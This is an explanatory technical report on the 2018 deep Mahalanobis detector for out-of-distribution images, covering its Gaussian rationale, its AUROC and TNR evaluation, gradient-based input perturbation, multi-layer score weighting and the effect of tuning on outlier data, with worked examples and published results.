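# Input perturbation, layer weighting and outlier tuning in the 2018 deep Mahalanobis detector

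## The Mahalanobis score and how detectors of unfamiliar inputs are tested

The deep Mahalanobis detector is a method for recognizing inputs to an image classifier that are unlike the classifier's training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it for already trained neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the network's features for an image are from the features of the training classes. The paper's best results combine this distance with a small gradient-based change to each image and a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. For those results, Lee and colleagues tuned both additions on samples from the same outlier datasets they used to test the detector. They also tried tuning without outliers, using familiar images and copies altered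 to mislead the classifier. The detector then did about as well in most tests but much worse in a few. In the worst case, the share of outliers it rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

### Why a classifier should be able to abstain

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will sort a photograph of a house number into one of those ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical model that returns confident diagnoses for cases it should have flagged for a person. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, mention that a system that detects an unfamiliar input can call in a human, move to a safe state or decline to answer.

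In 1970, Chow derived the trade-off between errors and rejections for a classifier that can abstain. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) treats that result as the formal core of deferral in medical imaging today. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) recommends a set of candidate labels when several diagnoses remain plausible, and deferral when the image has shifted too far from the data on which the system is reliable. The detectors here are meant for deferral. Researchers call inputs from the same distribution as the training data in-distribution, and those from a different distribution outliers or out-of-distribution (OOD) samples.

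The obvious warning sign would be low confidence in the classifier's own output. The final layer of a network computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities:

$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, modest differences between them can produce probabilities close to 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on characters in printed typefaces.

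Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a ReLU network's top probability arbitrarily close to 1. The units of a ReLU network keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, in each of which the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $t$, $tx$ eventually stays in a single region, where the logits equal $tVx+a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. For almost every $x$, the gap between the top logit and the others then grows in proportion to $t$, and the top probability tends to 1. The proof needs only the weak condition that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge,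 the result does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

### From features to a score

The Mahalanobis score sets the softmax output aside and works one step earlier. Write $f(x)$ for the output of the penultimate layer, the last layer of features before the classifier's output. For the ResNet in the 2018 experiments this is a list of 512 numbers. The first step is to run all $N$ training images through the network and average the features of each class $c$, which has $N_c$ images:

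$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i).$$

Next comes the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which features vary together. The detector uses a tied covariance, meaning one matrix for all classes:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}.$$

For a new input $x$, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, takes the smallest and puts a minus sign in front:

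$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr).$$

A higher $M(x)$ means a more familiar input. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the detector rejects the input as an outlier. The method does not require retraining the network.

The work is in the factor $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. With the identity matrix in its place, the formula would give the ordinary (squared) Euclidean distance, and the two can disagree about which of two inputs is stranger. Take a feature space with two dimensions and two classes of four training points each. Class A has the points (−2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5), and class B has the same pattern ten units to the right. The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). Both classes have variance 4 in the horizontal direction and 0.25 in the vertical one, with no correlation, so

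$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two new inputs have features $p=(3,0)$ and $q=(0,1.5)$, and class A is nearest to both. By Euclidean distance, $q$ is more familiar, since it is 1.5 from the mean and $p$ is 3 from it. The squared Mahalanobis distances are $0.25\times 9=2.25$ for $p$ and $4\times 2.25=9$ for $q$, so $M(p)=-2.25$ and $M(q)=-9$. Every training point has a score of −2, so $p$ is almost ordinary and $q$ is very unusual. A threshold of −5 keeps $p$ and rejects $q$. No Euclidean threshold can do that, because one strict enough to reject $q$ would also reject $p$ and all eight training points, which lie about 2.06 from their means.

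A large distance is evidence that an input's features are atypical, which is slightly different from evidence that the input is an outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this objection to feature-based detectors in general. If the network maps an image from another distribution to features close to a class mean, the detector will accept the image whatever the threshold.

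### The Gaussian argument for the score

Lee and colleagues motivate the formula with a piece of classical statistics. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$, that all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ has prior probability $\pi_c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features is proportional to

$$\pi_c\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)\right).$$

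Expanding the product gives a term $-\tfrac12 f(x)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels on division by the sum over classes. What remains is a softmax classifier with logits

$$z_c=\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f(x)-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c.$$

Lee and colleagues infer from this match that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" the Gaussian model. If they do, $M(x)$ is twice the log density of the features under the nearest class, up to a constant, and a low score means that the input is improbable given the training data. The cancelled term also helps explain why the score can detect unfamiliar inputs that softmax confidence misses. This term grows in magnitude as the features move away from the origin, and it affects $M(x)$ but not the class probabilities.

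The derivation shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax layer can also separate classes of many other shapes, so the classes in a trained softmax network may not be Gaussian. To support the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the softmax output. In five of six cases the two differed by about half a percentage point or less. The exception was a DenseNet on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, where the Mahalanobis classifier reached 74.01% and the softmax output 77.64%. These results are decent evidence that the means and the shared covariance capture what separates the classes, but little evidence about the density far from the classes, where the outliers are.

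Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption that all classes share one covariance implausible. A softmax layer compares features with class weights through inner products, so its decisions depend largely on angle, and the classes tend to spread outward from the origin in different directions. This gives them different covariances. Müller and Hein found that in several newer networks, the length of the feature vector varies far more, within and between classes, than a Gaussian model with a shared covariance allows.

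### Two measures of detection

A detector's accuracy depends on its threshold, so researchers mostly report two figures that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution sample scores higher than a random outlier. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. TNR at 95% TPR (true negative rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers that the detector rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution samples. Some papers report its complement, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% TPR.

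Suppose a detector scores twenty familiar images and five outliers. Eighteen of the familiar images score above −5, one scores −8 and one −12. The outliers score −6, −10, −15, −20 and −30. A threshold of −9 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images, which is 95%, and rejects four of the five outliers, so the TNR is 80%. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one familiar image and one outlier in which the familiar image scores higher. There are 18 such pairs for the outlier at −6, 19 for the one at −10 and 20 for each of the other three, so the AUROC is 97 out of 100, or 97%. If the outlier at −10 scored −7 instead, the AUROC would fall only to 96%, but the TNR would fall to 60%. Near the top of the scale, detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore let through very different numbers of outliers.

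AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Hendrycks and Gimpel could still use softmax confidence as a detector. Average confidence on the MNIST noise was 91%, but the AUROC was 90% because real digits usually received even higher confidence. Neither AUROC nor a result at 95% TPR reflects how rare outliers are in practice. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a threshold at 95% TPR rejects about fifty familiar inputs for each outlier that arrives.

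### The 2018 test bed

Lee and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, both convolutional networks, on each of three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are small color pictures in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits from house numbers. The test images from each network's training dataset served as the familiar inputs, and other datasets supplied the outliers. For the CIFAR networks, these were SVHN, TinyImageNet (10,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes) and LSUN (10,000 images of ten kinds of scene). For the SVHN networks, CIFAR-10 replaced SVHN. Testing each of the six trained networks on three outlier datasets gave 18 pairs of network and outlier dataset.

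The detector had two rivals. One was the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which takes the highest class probability as the score and has nothing to tune. The other was ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built by rescaling the logits before the softmax and slightly changing each image to raise the top probability. The softmax baseline left a lot of room for improvement, as the results that Lee and colleagues report for it show:

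| Training set | Outliers | DenseNet: TNR at 95% TPR / AUROC (%) | ResNet: TNR at 95% TPR / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2 / 89.9 | 32.5 / 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 58.9 / 94.1 | 44.7 / 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 66.6 / 95.4 | 45.4 / 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7 / 82.7 | 20.3 / 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 17.6 / 71.7 | 20.4 / 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 16.7 / 70.8 | 18.8 / 75.8 |
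| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 69.3 / 91.9 | 78.3 / 92.9 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 79.8 / 94.8 | 79.0 / 93.5 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 77.1 / 94.1 | 74.3 / 91.6 |

Twelve of the 18 pairs use TinyImageNet or LSUN images that Liang and colleagues shrank to 32 by 32 pixels and released. According to *CSI* (2020), faulty resizing left artifacts in these images that make them easy to detect from simple input statistics. With corrected LSUN images, the AUROC of softmax confidence for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.7% to 87.5%, and that of a stronger detector dropped from 97.7% to 93.5%. High scores on these pairs are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that a detector works well. The tests also don't pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where the outliers resemble the training images much more closely.

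Lee and colleagues tabulate the score without either addition for only one pair, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers. The score rejected 54.51% of the outliers at 95% TPR, with an AUROC of 93.92%. The corresponding figures were 32.47% and 89.88% for the softmax baseline, and 86.55% and 96.65% for ODIN with settings chosen on SVHN samples.

Kamoi and Kobayashi analysed this pair to find why the bare score does better. Euclidean distance reached an AUROC of only 89.33%, about the same as softmax confidence. They then split the 512 feature dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared components along these directions, each divided by its variance, so directions in which the training data barely vary receive the most weight. The first nine components alone gave an AUROC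 of 88.09%, and the other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly better than all of them together. However, the first nine supported a classification accuracy of 94.1%, and the rest only 20.5%. So the score seems to work mainly by detecting unusual variation in directions that the classifier hardly uses, which is hard to reconcile with the Gaussian explanation based on class probabilities.

The bare score is still used. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies it to tissue images. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found Mahalanobis detectors competitive on modern vision networks, though the same formula can do well on one pretrained model and fail on another.

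Müller and Hein describe the bare distance as "hyperparameter-free". The means and covariance come straight from the training data, and the threshold follows from the share of familiar inputs that a user wants to accept. Only the two additions require choosing a noise magnitude ε, which sets the size of the change to each image, and fitting a weight α for each layer's score.

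## Changing the input to raise its score

In input perturbation, which Lee and colleagues call input pre-processing, the detector shifts every pixel of an image slightly before measuring its score, in the direction that makes the image look more familiar. The noise magnitude ε sets the size of the shift. The detector shifts all inputs, because the outliers have not yet been identified, so the step helps only if it affects in-distribution images and outliers differently. Lee and colleagues report its separate effect for one pair, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers, where it raised the share of outliers rejected from 54.5% with the bare score to 92.3%. They did not explain the improvement. Later experiments suggest that an earlier detector's reason for using the step does not apply to the Mahalanobis score.

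### The formula and the algorithm

For an image $x$ with Mahalanobis score $M(x)$, the perturbed image is

$$\hat x = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x M(x)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x M(x)$ has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. The sign function turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Each pixel value with a nonzero entry therefore moves up or down by exactly ε, regardless of the entry's size. To a first approximation, this gives the largest increase in the score of any change that moves no pixel value by more than ε.

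The detector carries out the step as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and find the class mean nearest to its features in Mahalanobis distance.
2. Keep that class fixed and backpropagate the squared distance to the pixels. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backward through the network, layer by layer, and yields the derivative of the distance with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by ε in the direction that shortens the distance.
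4. Run the changed image through the network.
5. Measure the squared distance from the new features to every class mean, and take minus the smallest as the score.

The class nearest to the changed image can differ from the one found in the first step. If it does, the last step uses the new class to compute the score.

When the detector combines scores from several layers, it perturbs the original image separately for each layer, using that layer's class means and covariance. Each test image therefore has one perturbed version per layer, all made with the same ε. The detector uses these versions only for detection, and the classifier can still label the original image.

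If the features are the pixel values, the nearest class mean to both inputs from the earlier example, $p=(3,0)$ and $q=(0,1.5)$, is $(0,0)$. The gradient of the score is then $-2\hat\Sigma^{-1}x$, which equals $(-1.5,0)$ for $p$ and $(0,-12)$ for $q$. With ε = 0.1, $p$ moves to $(2.9,0)$ and $q$ to $(0,1.4)$. The score rises from −2.25 to −2.10 for the almost ordinary input $p$ and from −9 to −7.84 for the unusual input $q$. Here the unusual input gains more, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 6.75 to 5.74.

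### The origin of the step in ODIN

Lee and colleagues adapted the step from ODIN, where it raises the softmax probability of the predicted class. ODIN first divides the logits $z_c$ by a temperature $T$, which makes the probabilities less extreme when $T$ is large:

$$S_c(x;T)=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{c'}e^{z_{c'}/T}}.$$

With $\hat y$ for the predicted class, the perturbed image is

$$\tilde x = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr).$$

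The two minus signs cancel, so this is the same kind of step as in the Mahalanobis detector, with the log probability in place of $M(x)$.

Liang and colleagues gave a reason to expect in-distribution images to gain more. For small ε, a first-order expansion gives

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T)\approx\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)+\varepsilon\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr\rVert_1,$$

where the 1-norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An image gains in proportion to how strongly its log probability reacts to the pixels. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, at a temperature of 1,000, Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the outlier datasets. The difference remained when they compared images with the same softmax score. That comparison is the more important one, because it means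 that the step can separate images that the score alone cannot.

With both the temperature and the step, ODIN cut the false positive rate at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3% for this network on cropped TinyImageNet images. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) examined the two parts separately on chest X-rays and ordinary images, and attributed the gain mainly to the perturbation, especially on the X-rays. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), the network learned to output a confidence score alongside its prediction, and the same kind of step again raised the score more for in-distribution images than for outliers. These results support ODIN's explanation fairly well where the score measures the network's confidence, but the gradients of a distance in feature space need not follow the same pattern.

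### How the step differs from random noise and from an attack

Lee and colleagues describe the step as adding "small controlled noise". A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected, "What is added is not noise." The step involves no randomness, so the same image always receives the same change.

The signed step also changes the score much more than a random step of the same size. If each pixel value moved up or down by ε at random, the expected change in the score would be zero to first order, and its standard deviation would be ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The signed step changes the score by ε times the gradient's 1-norm. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. If all the gradient entries had the same size, the signed step would change the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as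 a typical random step.

The step has more in common with an adversarial attack, a deliberate change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image by

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(y^*,P(y\mid x))\bigr),$$

where $y^*$ is the true class and $\ell$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, FGSM cut the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.67% to 23.98%. ODIN's step is the reverse of this attack, with the predicted class in place of the true one, and so it needs no label. If the prediction is correct and the temperature is 1, the two steps are exact opposites. The Mahalanobis step also makes an image look more familiar, but it follows the gradient of a distance instead of the classification loss, so it is not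 simply FGSM with the sign reversed. Someone who wanted to slip an outlier past the detector could use the same step, because it raises an outlier's score too.

### Which inputs gain more

The same NIPS reviewer asked why the step improves detection, and after reading the authors' response still thought the paper lacked analysis. The published version states only that the perturbation can help separate the two groups. The analysis in this part is original to this report and applies the expansion of Liang and colleagues to the Mahalanobis score.

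Write $d(x)$ for the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean, so that $M(x)=-d(x)^2$. Write $s(x)=\lVert\nabla_x d(x)\rVert_1$ for the local slope, the rate at which the distance falls as ε grows from zero. For a small step, the gain in score is ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients of $M$:

$$M(\hat x)-M(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x M(x)\rVert_1=2\,\varepsilon\,d(x)\,s(x).$$

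Outliers tend to be farther from the class means, so the factor $d(x)$ tends to give them a larger gain. If the features are a linear function of the pixels, the slope depends only on the direction in which an input's features deviate from the mean, so an input twice as far away in the same direction gains twice as much.

A larger gain for outliers narrows the gap between scores but does not necessarily change their order, and AUROC depends only on the order. Sorting images by score is the same as sorting them by distance, and a small step shortens each distance by about $\varepsilon s(x)$. If the slope $s(x)$ is the same for every image, every distance shrinks by the same amount and the order stays the same. A small step helps only if in-distribution images have larger slopes than the outliers the detector confuses them with. A linear map can produce this difference in slopes only if the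 two groups deviate in different directions. A neural network could also produce it if its features responded more strongly to pixel changes near the training data than far from it.

There is some reason to expect the opposite. The slope is steeper in directions of low variance. In the example with $p$ and $q$, it is 0.5 horizontally and 2 vertically. SVHN images stand out mainly in low-variance directions, so they should have the larger slopes if the network's features are about equally sensitive to the pixels in all directions.

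The perturbation can correct a wrong ranking or make it worse, depending on the slopes. Suppose an in-distribution image has distance 2 and an outlier has distance 1.8. Their scores are −4 and −3.24, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. Assume each distance falls at a constant slope during the step. If the in-distribution image has slope 10 and the outlier slope 1, a step of ε = 0.1 shortens the distances to 1 and 1.7. The scores become −1 and −2.89, which is the right order. If the slopes are swapped, the scores become −3.61 and −0.64, and the gap in the outlier's favor grows from 0.76 to 2.97.

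| Image | Slope | Score at ε = 0 | Score at ε = 0.1 | Score at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 10 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| Outlier | 1 | −3.24 | −2.89 | −1.69 |
| In-distribution | 1 | −4 | −3.61 | −2.25 |
| Outlier | 10 | −3.24 | −0.64 | −10.24 |

In the last column, where ε = 0.5, the step moves an image with slope 10 so far past the class mean that it ends up farther away than it started. In the first pair, this overshoot undoes the benefit and leaves a larger error than before the step. In the second pair, it puts the images in the right order by a wide margin. The step is meant to make every input look more familiar, but it can also help when it fails to do so for outliers.

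### Tests of the explanation

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether ODIN's explanation holds for the Mahalanobis score. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the perturbation moved the penultimate-layer features of SVHN images farther than those of CIFAR-10 images. At small ε, the Mahalanobis distances of SVHN images therefore fell more than those of CIFAR-10 images, contrary to what Liang and colleagues had observed for softmax scores. As ε increased, the average SVHN distance reached a minimum and then climbed much faster than the CIFAR-10 average. At ε = 0.01, the CIFAR-10 average was still below its starting value, while the SVHN average was far above it. Under these conditions, the perturbation raised the AUROC of the detector that combines several layers from 98.37% to 99.14%.

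Kamoi and Kobayashi then repeated the measurements on other networks and datasets. Detection improved when the step moved the outliers' features sufficiently farther than those of in-distribution images. It did not improve in some cases where the step failed to push the outliers far enough away, or when the in-distribution features moved farther, as ODIN's explanation requires. These comparisons use averages from a limited set of cases, and an average distance doesn't determine how individual images rank. Still, they are the most direct evidence on how the step works in the Mahalanobis detector, and they suggest that it moves outliers past the class means. If so, the benefit depends on a step large enough to do this to outliers but too small to do it to in-distribution images.

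Other experiments also found that the benefit varies with the outliers. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) tried a range of values of ε for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. At least one value improved detection when the outliers came from SVHN. With LSUN, TinyImageNet and STL-10 (another set of object photographs), the step made detection worse, so the best value was zero. Lee and colleagues also used SVHN when they reported the large separate effect of the step, so their result is a poor guide to its effect on other outliers.

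A detector can also be used to flag familiar images that the classifier has misclassified. In the same experiments, larger values of ε made all the tested detectors worse at this, even with SVHN as outliers. A test with outliers alone would not show this drawback. When the task was to catch both outliers and misclassified images, taking no step was again the best choice.

In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) instead change the input in several small steps that lower a softmax-based score, and keep the lowest value reached. They expected confidence to fall further for outliers than for in-distribution images, and confirmed this for a single step on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average false positive rate over six outlier datasets was 37.2% for softmax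 confidence alone, 31.4% with the downward steps added, and 63.8% for ODIN. Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's poor results to outliers that resemble the training data, because the upward step raises the confidence of these outliers while that of in-distribution images is already near the maximum. ODIN also rescales the logits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the step.

The two ideas conflict to first order, because upward and downward steps of the same size change a score by equal and opposite amounts. An image whose score rises more with one step therefore falls more with the other. Temperature may explain part of the disagreement. Without temperature scaling, the derivative of the top probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at a probability of 60% and only about 0.01 at 99%. The score of a confidently classified image therefore hardly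 changes in either direction. The high temperature that Liang and colleagues used removes this saturation. Chen and colleagues applied the reversed step only to softmax-based scores, so their results do not show which direction is better for a distance-based score.

### The size of the step

Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values. One was zero, so tuning could switch the step off. Five lay between 0.0005 and 0.0024, and the other five ranged from 0.005 to 0.2. They used the same list for ODIN, for which Liang and colleagues had originally searched 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighboring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. A step of 0.002 is then about half a level, which is too small to see, and a step of 0.2 is 51 levels.

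The main risk of a large ε is overshooting. Liang and colleagues found that a very large ε made ODIN worse, and suggested that the second-order and higher terms in the expansion were no longer negligible. The gradient describes the score only near the original image, so a long step can go past the point where moving in that direction raises the score. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, recommend halving the chosen ε when a coarse search may have overshot. They choose ε using only in-distribution images, which assumes, as ODIN does, that the step raises the scores of those images more than the scores of out-of-distribution images. They also applied this method to the Mahalanobis score, although Kamoi and Kobayashi had reason to doubt the assumption for that score.

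The best value of ε depends on the outliers, as the results for SVHN and LSUN showed. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) therefore tried the same eleven values for the Mahalanobis detector and recorded the best result for each pair of familiar and outlier datasets. When no outliers were available in advance, it set ε to zero.

### Computing cost

Without perturbation, the score needs only the forward pass that the classifier already makes. Perturbing the input uses that pass to find the nearest class, then adds a backward pass to compute the gradient and another forward pass to score the changed image. Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, point out that forward and backward passes take almost the same time, so the step makes inference take about three times as long. They include the slowdown and the sensitivity of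 the results to ε among their reasons for a detector that doesn't perturb the input.

Their estimate is for a single perturbed image. If each layer has its own perturbed image, the layers can share the first forward pass, but each needs its own backward pass and second forward pass. Three layers therefore need seven passes instead of one, although the passes for earlier layers run through only part of the network. The extra computation matters most in systems that have to respond quickly, such as those in vehicles.

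### The step in current software

In the Python library pytorch-ood, the standard Mahalanobis detector cites the 2018 paper but computes the distance without perturbing the input (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*). Users who want the perturbation have to choose a separate detector, MahalanobisODIN, which follows the procedure above for one set of features, including the new search for the nearest class. Its default ε is 0.002, one of the eleven values from the 2018 paper.

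The separate detector also has an optional setting for networks that rescale each color channel before processing an image. This setting divides the step by the channel's standard deviation, so that ε is measured on the original pixel scale. The method needs gradients, which PyTorch's inference mode does not track, so the library issues a warning and switches that mode off while it computes the step.

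## Combining the scores of several layers

Lee and colleagues also combine scores from several layers, a method they call feature ensemble. The detector computes a Mahalanobis score at several depths of one network and sums them, with a weight α for each layer. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers, this raised the share of outliers rejected from 54.5% to 91.5%, nearly as much as input perturbation did. The weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate familiar images from example outliers, so they depend on which layers those particular outliers stand out in.

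### One score per layer

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of blocks. The output of a block is a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly the image matches one learned pattern at each position. Early blocks respond mostly to edges, colors and textures, and late blocks to whatever distinguishes the classes. Lee and colleagues take the output at the end of every dense block of the DenseNet and every residual block of the ResNet. They then average each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. If $h_{\ell,k,i,j}(x)$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in layer $\ell$, and the grid has $H_\ell$ rows and $W_\ell$ columns, the feature is

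$$f_{\ell,k}(x)=\frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{i,j}h_{\ell,k,i,j}(x).$$

The detector computes a score $M_\ell(x)$ at every layer as it does at the penultimate one, using class means and a tied covariance fitted to that layer's features. The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. Because the detector finds the nearest class separately at each layer, an image can be closest to the cat mean in an early layer and the truck mean in a late one, and the sum doesn't penalize the disagreement.

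Lee and colleagues say they average over positions for computational efficiency. One of their NIPS reviewers asked whether averaging was also necessary for estimating the covariance, and for large layers it is. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 values. Their covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are too few to make it invertible. After averaging, the matrix has 4,096 entries. But an oddity in a small part of the image changes the averages only slightly. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, averaged features in the same way and found that larger gray squares pasted onto chest X-rays were easier to detect than smaller ones.

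The same reviewer doubted that features are Gaussian anywhere except very deep in the network. The argument that links Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier applies only to the features that feed the softmax, and Lee and colleagues tested the assumption only on those features. Averaging over many positions may make the early features somewhat closer to Gaussian, but the case for using the score on those layers depends on how well it detects outliers.

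The layer ensemble uses a single network, with no further training, whereas an ensemble in machine learning usually combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. It also differs from a plain sum, in which every α equals 1. Layers with more channels produce larger distances, because the average squared distance from a training image to its own class mean is exactly the number of features. In the earlier example with two features, every training point had a squared distance of 2. If the features are Gaussian, the standard deviation of this squared distance is $\sqrt{2F}$ for $F$ features, which is about 11 for 64 channels and 32 for 512. A plain sum would therefore give the wider layer almost three times the influence, however poor it was at detecting outliers. To prevent this, Anthony and Kamnitsas subtract each layer's mean training score and divide by the standard deviation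 before adding scores within a part of the network.

### Which outliers stand out at which depth

Lee and colleagues plotted the AUROC of the score at different blocks of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tested four sets of abnormal images: TinyImageNet, LSUN, SVHN and adversarial images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Early blocks often did better than the final features, for example on TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool. The trends on the ResNet were similar. The proposed reason is that early layers keep more information about the particular input, which later layers discard once it no longer helps classification.

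Some of the early layers' advantage on TinyImageNet and LSUN, two of the three examples, could come from resizing artifacts in the images, which early layers are well placed to detect.

Medical images show the same dependence on depth without that flaw. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the score after every operation of a ResNet-18, with a separate covariance for each class. Gray squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and white rings at a different depth. They then tested real differences between images, using two networks trained to recognize fluid around the lungs from X-rays. One network was trained on X-rays without medical devices, with X-rays showing pacemakers as outliers. The other was trained on men's X-rays, with women's X-rays as outliers. Detection at the last hidden layer was close to chance on both, with AUROCs of 57.1% for pacemakers and 55.6% for women's X-rays.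 The best single positions reached 75.1% and 72.2%, at different depths. Anthony and Kamnitsas used the outliers themselves to find these positions, so the figures show how much information the network holds, not the performance a user could expect.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, helps explain what the early layers detect. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier on tissue images and tested detectors on images of the same kind that came mainly from different scanners. The penultimate layer alone had an AUROC of 58.6%, and the layer ensemble had 99.2%. The ensemble also separated images almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all differed, but it did much worse when only the cell type differed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the ensemble's strength comes from detecting changes in basic features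 such as edges, shapes and colors. This is useful if a hospital wants to know about a new scanner, but it also means the ensemble can flag images that show the same kinds of cell and that the classifier may label correctly.

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted weights to the four main stages of ResNets and compared the weights for different outliers. The weights favored early stages for some outliers to tissue images, middle stages for some outliers to videos of gallbladder surgery, and late stages for ImageNet. Even for a single ImageNet classifier, two sets of outliers that both resemble the training images led to clearly different weights.

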